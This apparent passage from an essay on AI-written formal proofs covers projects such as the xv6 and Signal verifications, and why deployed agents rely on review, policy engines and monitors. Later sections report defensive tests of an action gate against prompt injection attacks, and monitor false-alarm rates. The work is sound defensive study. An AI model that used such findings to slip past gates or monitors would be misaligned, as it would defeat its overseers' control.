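Proofs about machine code also remove the need to trust the compiler, but each proof applies to only one compiled file. A new version of the library, or the same version compiled with different settings, needs a new proof. Repeating the proofs this way would have been infeasible at half a day of expert work per line of code, and is practical only if agents can do it cheaply.

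### An operating system in 102 days

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, from MIT, is the closest recent comparison with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system whose core has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. AI agents running in Claude Code wrote the proofs, about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The project took 102 days from the first idea, including building its framework.

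The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can reply only with `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. To prove this, the agents had to cover eight processor cores working at once, interrupts at any moment, and power failures during disk writes. An operating system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can run xv6 and see that it prints. The proof does not rule out one program learning another's secrets.

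The table compares these projects with seL4:

| Project | Program | Proof | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 per line of code |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million lines | 240 per line of code, 183 per instruction |
| One OSS-Fuzz program, 2026 | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 lines | 33 per instruction |

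The ratio of proof length to code length is ten times as high for xv6 as for the original seL4 proof. Some of the difference arises because the xv6 proof is about individual machine instructions, while the seL4 figure is for a proof about C code. AI models may also write longer proofs than people do, and there is little reason to keep a proof short when nobody reads it.

Verifying xv6 took much less human time per line of code than verifying seL4. If both researchers had worked on xv6 for eight hours on each of the 102 days, they would have spent 204 person-days, or about 15 minutes per line, compared with about four hours for seL4. The systems and theorems differ too much for an exact comparison, and the MIT team could build on decades of earlier research, but these differences alone don't easily explain a factor of about 16.

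Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan for the agents in detail and were "heavily involved" in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper, but they did not need to inspect the proofs.

They also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official formal description of RISC-V. The bug in the RISC-V description is more worrying for verification in general, because that description is part of the trusted base.

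### Signal's encryption code

Google DeepMind applied the same approach to the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that agents in a system called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions, in a proof of over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million lines for the whole study.

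The implementation of a protocol such as Signal's can be insecure even if the design is secure, because a programmer may get one step wrong, as happened with the message counter in hpke-rs. A proof about a complete compiled program is less likely to miss such mistakes, because it must cover every instruction the program can run, including those in wrappers.

The agents verified a small program made for the purpose, which uses Signal's library libsignal to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. The proof covers selected security guarantees for that program, not all of libsignal or the phone app. Like the seL4 team, the agents proved a strong result about a carefully chosen part, but at a scale of proof that no human team has attempted.

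### What the provers could not do

In early 2026, AI provers still left much of the work to people. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and gave some of the resulting proof obligations to two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph. For a function that chooses a number subject to several limits, Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the permitted maximum. It first proved two small lemmas that other proofs can reuse.

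Klaus and colleagues found that the provers reliably handled case distinctions, simple arithmetic and routine simplification. People had to find the loop invariants and, for some algebraic identities, the right library theorems. They also had to choose the axioms that describe code outside the proof. Klaus and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin, since it consists of two published proofs and some informal experiments.

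Part of this list soon went out of date. By October, Claude had written proofs that a library never crashes on inputs up to 64 MB. Such proofs must cover loops that run millions of times, which requires invariants or something equivalent. Choosing axioms is different, because searching for proofs can't show whether an axiom about a real bank is true.

Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes another project that began before agents were good at this work. The company develops Monad, a blockchain, which is a shared record of payments that many computers maintain. To save time, Monad accepts a payment based on a balance that is a few steps old. If the payer has since spent the money and can't cover the fee, the whole system would halt. Monad therefore holds back a small reserve in each account, with some exceptions.

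In July 2025, proving in Rocq that every accepted payment can cover its fee took four person-weeks by hand. The company would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the proof, cutting the time to less than a week. This is a guess, because nobody has repeated the work.

The proof exposed a flaw in the design. The system checked the reserve only for the person who sent a payment, but one person's payment can start a program that empties someone else's account. In June 2026, Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same design document and asked for a review without a proof. The model missed this flaw but found a different one.

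Category Labs reports that AI agents often need days to prove a statement, and sometimes spend days trying to prove one that is false. When asked directly for a counterexample, they often find one at once. Asking for a counterexample before asking for a proof can therefore save days of work.

This also means a specification can be useful before anyone proves anything. A later bug in the C++ code that carried out the reserve check crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the bug when given the code and design document. When given a formal specification of the function, the model first produced a faulty argument that the code was correct, then found the bug when asked for a counterexample.

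### The price of computing

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of the theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. They produced about six billion tokens of output, or roughly 460 per line. At a hypothetical price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost about $150,000, not counting the cost of the text the agents had to read.

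This is a lot to spend on a proof, but one or two experts might cost about as much for a year, and mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. The figure is for mathematics, so we can't infer from it the cost of the proofs about the 123 libraries, which may well be more repetitive and so cheaper per line.

Organisation mattered as well as the amount of computing. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared plan showing the theorems still to prove and how they depended on each other.

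Individuals can complete smaller projects. Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes.

### Kleppmann's prediction a year later

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that producing proofs would become fully automatic within a few years, and that formal verification would then enter the mainstream of software engineering. At the time, an expert still had to guide the models. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code could complete many difficult steps by itself, but the writer had to act as its "project manager".

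He was right about the effort of finding proofs, and sooner than he had suggested. The library and xv6 projects both appeared within 11 months. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) considers it hard to deny that verification has become mainstream, citing the growing number of start-ups and the leading developers who now discuss it. This is good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of use, since most deployed systems still run without proofs.

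Kleppmann was too optimistic about proof checkers. He argued that a model's mistakes do no harm because it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. Seven months later, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. His argument still holds for honest mistakes.

He also expected the difficulty to shift to specifications, but thought writing one was far quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is probably true, but the comparison matters less now that agents write the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer may run out of memory, and which operations can be interrupted halfway. An AI model can suggest answers, but only the people who need the queue know which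 ones are acceptable.

Proofs that are easy to produce also make it harder to judge a claim that software is "formally verified". Keles observes that when a proof took years, readers could assume the property was not trivial, and other experts examined the proof closely. An agent can now prove a trivial property of a large program in an afternoon. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine. Keles wants people to drop the phrase and say which properties of which program they have proved.

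Proving the budget theorem was always a small part of the work on the payment account. The theorem takes about a dozen lines of Lean, which an experienced user could write in minutes. Making proofs easier to produce helps more with the surrounding code. For example, an AI agent could now prove that the invoice reader never crashes.

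## Why most deployed systems do without proofs

Proofs about software became much easier to produce in 2026, but companies that run AI agents have mostly relied on other safeguards. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed answers about 86 systems in use or on trial. Among the 31 respondents who reported how they check an agent's work, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The survey closed in October 2025, before AI agents could write proofs on the scale of the xv6 project, so some of these teams may have changed their methods since.

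### What deployments use instead

Most of the agents in the survey have little room to do harm. About two-thirds take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. One agent described in Pan and colleagues' 20 interviews investigates failures and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Others work in a sandbox until their changes pass a set of checks, or have the same access rights as the employee they assist. Most of these measures work without a formal specification because a person judges the result. Coding agents are unusual because compilers and test suites can quickly check much of their work.

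Some companies add a policy engine. Oracle describes a design that combines one with learned filters, which look for signs of prompt injection or personal data. In its example, an agent cleaning up a cloud account proposes to shut down a machine that looks idle. The engine blocks the shutdown if the machine belongs to a live service and nobody has approved the change. Oracle stresses that the engine checks the proposed action and does not prove the agent correct.

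A few lines of ordinary code can do the same job. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests small Python functions that compare a tool call with the database before the call runs. These functions can also help an agent complete more tasks, by stopping mistakes that would make the rest of a task impossible. For the payment account, such a function would do the same addition as the check in Lean.

### Missing specifications, reviewers and models

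For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who verify software and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twelve named the proof itself as one of the hardest parts, a complaint that applies much less today. Making proofs easier to produce does less to address the other complaints.

Eleven said that verification needs well-defined requirements or is of little use without them. One said "the bottleneck" was getting the user's intent out of their head and into writing. Agents often do work for which nobody has written such requirements. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that helps clinics get approval from insurers. Its developers could hardly have listed every acceptable application in advance, and they learn of some mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost.

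Requirements also change. The interviewees preferred to verify code that stays much the same, whereas a shop may revise its refund rules every few months. Each revision needs a new specification, which someone must review. *ProofPatch* (2026) presents a tool that reduces this review work. The tool attaches a person's approval to a Lean statement and all the definitions behind it, and keeps the approval only while their meaning stays the same. Changing the budget limit from 2000 to 1000 + 1000 would leave the approval in place, but changing the definition of `fee` from 15 to 20 would cancel it, even though the theorem's text would be unchanged.

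Few people can do this reviewing. Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said that verification requires a lot of expertise, and 15 found it hard to discuss with non-experts. One said specifications were harder to understand than code. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites surveys in which experts listed poor training among the main barriers, along with academic tools that nobody maintains professionally.

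AI makes it easier to start writing formal proofs. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes using it to complete a sizeable proof in Lean with no earlier experience of the language. But Donaldson expects the result to be many people who know enough to be effective and fewer with deep expertise. Judging a subtle specification may well require that deep expertise.

Older software is also hard to verify. A proof about a program needs an exact definition of what each instruction in its language does. COBOL, which banks and governments still use widely, has no complete definition of this kind. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, each vendor's version differs, and researchers who attempted a definition in the 1990s acknowledged that it covered only 40% of the language. Outside services are often even harder to verify because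 their customers cannot see the code. In five of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, connecting an agent to older systems with their own security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do.

### When the code changes

A proof about a program applies to one version of it. Donaldson recounts that after the seL4 team added a single feature to their verified operating system core, re-verifying it took about a person-year. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that the proofs for their verified authorisation engine became more fragile as the code grew, and eventually delayed deployments. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that only organisations with dedicated teams, typically large technology companies, could keep proofs up to date.

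Even harmless edits can break a proof. The proof of `step_ok`, the theorem that a single payment respects the budget, begins by replacing `step` with its definition and then splits the if-then-else into two cases. Suppose a programmer moves the body of `step` into a new function called `stepCore`, which changes nothing about the payments. The proof now finds a call to `stepCore` where it expects an if-then-else, and fails. Adding one name repairs it:

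```
unfold step; split <;> assumption             -- now fails
unfold step stepCore; split <;> assumption    -- works
```

In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured how often proofs break when programs are refactored. They edited small Lean programs and used Lean to confirm that each edit left the program's results unchanged. When the edit moved code into a new function, only about 4% of handwritten proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of proofs by specialised AI provers. Most breaks were minor. Where a repair involving a single name was possible in principle, it fixed 51 of 54 handwritten proofs and 58 of 85 AI proofs.

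Proofs are harder to keep up to date when real software changes. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) describes four attempts to use an AI model to update proofs for past changes to Python libraries. All four failed, although the model had only three tries each time. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) reports better results with OpenAI's Codex on a verified garbage collector, the part of a language's runtime that frees unused memory. Codex was good at local repairs, but people still set the goals and design constraints and corrected its approach.

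Repairs need the same protection against altered theorems as new proofs do. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a method in which the developers list the parts of the project that may change, and a separate program rejects any repair that changes anything else.

The messaging app Signal shows how proofs can fit into everyday development. In 2025 it introduced a protocol that keeps renewing a conversation's encryption keys in a way meant to withstand quantum computers. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, writing for the company behind libcrux, describes two kinds of checks:

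- An automatic tool called ProVerif checks models of the protocol's design. Signal's engineers updated these models themselves as the design changed.
- F* checks proofs that the Rust code never stops with an internal error, along with some proofs that it gives correct results.

Both run as part of the automated checks on the code, so engineers see an error if an edit breaks an expected invariant. The F* proofs cover only the core of the new code, and verifying all of Signal's software is still some way off. The arrangement also depends on the build running every proof, which the libcrux build reportedly did not do.

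In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification would never suit real software, because verifying a modified program might be as hard as verifying the original. Donaldson thinks this argument will be much weaker if AI can keep proofs up to date. Signal's experience supports this view for a small, critical component, but the failed attempts with Python suggest that it did not yet hold for ordinary libraries in 2026.

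### What a gate costs while it runs

Speed is rarely the main obstacle. The run-time monitor described by He and colleagues took negligible time compared with the language model. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, two-thirds of the agents are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond. Voice agents are an exception because they must keep up with a conversation.

Rejected actions can be a far bigger drawback. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate and proved its decision procedure correct once in Lean, so the agent does not have to prove anything. They tested it with five small and medium-sized Qwen models on customer-service tasks. Without the gate, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks but made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With the gate, they made no forbidden calls, and completed 68.9% of the tasks when it only refused a call and 70.9% when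 it also explained which rule the call had broken.

A second test used prompt injection attacks under a policy that let the agents read data but not change anything. The gate reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changes. The completion rate for telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, stayed at about 75%. The loss therefore came mostly from the policy's strictness, and a Python gate with the same policy would have caused it too. The gate also blocks any tool whose effects it cannot determine, such as general shell commands. Calls to such tools made up 13% of those it blocked during the attacks.

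Generic monitors have a similar problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would get about 293 false alarms daily.

A person or program then has to handle each refusal. The agent can try again, but in the customer-service test it eventually got only 9.1% of the refused actions through, even with explanations. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a similar call that the policy provably allows. For 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong detail, such as a refund to the wrong card, Lean found one, usually within a few milliseconds. They ran this search after the experiment, so the agents never used the results.

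A permitted alternative may not be what the user needs. If a bill is for 590 euros and only 585 is left in the budget, Lean can prove that paying 585 is allowed, but the user still owes the supplier 5 euros. A person has to decide whether to raise the limit, pay late or dispute the bill.

Ciliberto and colleagues recommend settling who answers for each unproved assumption before a contract starts. The bank might accept responsibility for never charging more than its stated maximum, and pay a refund from reserved funds if it does. Such an agreement compensates the account's owner but doesn't make the assumption true.

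### What certification and the law reward

In aviation, a proof can save a manufacturer work. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets developers meet some goals with formal analysis instead of tests or reviews. Airbus has replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs. Developers still have to run tests on the actual hardware.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, have seven levels. The top two require a formal model of the product's security policy, and the highest also requires a formal description of the product's high-level design. No level requires a proof about the source code. A certificate lets vendors sell to buyers who insist on one, such as some government agencies, but most products are certified at lower levels.

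The main rules for automated decisions offer no comparable reward. The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, make human oversight possible and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. This is a statistical standard, which suits learned models. According to its preamble, the Act should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A benefits calculator written in Catala would probably fall outside it, although such programs are the easiest to prove things about.

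The US market access rule, which Rashie's protocol for trading agents is meant to satisfy, does not require a proof either. Brokers must set credit or capital limits in advance, block orders that exceed them and review the controls regularly. The chief executive must certify compliance every year. A well-tested program can enforce such limits, so a proof gives the broker no clear legal advantage.

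Open-source software has a different incentive problem. If the maintainers of a popular library verify it, all its users benefit, but the maintainers bear most of the cost. Even a verified program may not attract users. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, yet it remains far less popular than the unverified OpenSSL. As *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out, one reason is that programs written for OpenSSL would have to be rewritten to use miTLS.

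### When a proof pays for itself

Suppose a company runs the bill-paying agent for many customers. Before each payment, a tested program decides whether the payment fits the customer's budget. The company is considering a proof about the real code that makes this decision and updates the record, which is a bigger job than the short budget theorem in Lean. The following figures are assumptions:

- Writing and reviewing the specification takes five days at 800 euros a day.
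- An AI agent finds the proof for 500 euros of computing.
- The code or the rules change four times a year, and each change takes half a day to review.
- With tests alone, there is a 2% chance each year of a fault that lets customers overspend. The proof lowers this to 0.5%, because the specification, the description of the bank or the unverified code may still be wrong.
- Such a fault costs 300 euros per account before somebody notices it.

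Over three years, the proof costs 4,000 + 500 + 3 × 1,600 = 9,300 euros, or 3,100 a year. It pays for itself if

(0.02 − 0.005) × loss from a fault > 3,100 euros

The loss from a fault therefore has to exceed about 207,000 euros, which corresponds to about 690 accounts. The table shows how this number depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Cost per year | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
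| None | €3,100 | 690 |
| An expert takes 20 days to write the proof | €8,267 | 1,840 |
| The proof is free | €2,933 | 650 |
| The code or the rules change every month | €6,300 | 1,400 |

Replacing the expert with an AI agent lowers the threshold by more than half. Making the proof free as well would hardly lower it further, because nearly all the remaining cost comes from people writing and reviewing the specification. Much of the saving is lost if the rule changes every month.

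For a single household, the proof would prevent an expected loss of 4.50 euros a year. Approving ten bills a month at a minute each would take the owner two hours a year, and the owner may notice a fraudulent bill that the budget proof would let through. For a trading system in which a fault could cost 10 million euros, the same reduction in risk would be worth 150,000 euros a year.

The reduction in risk from 2% to 0.5% is the least certain figure. If the tests were already so good that the proof lowered the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, the company would need about 3,400 accounts to justify the proof.
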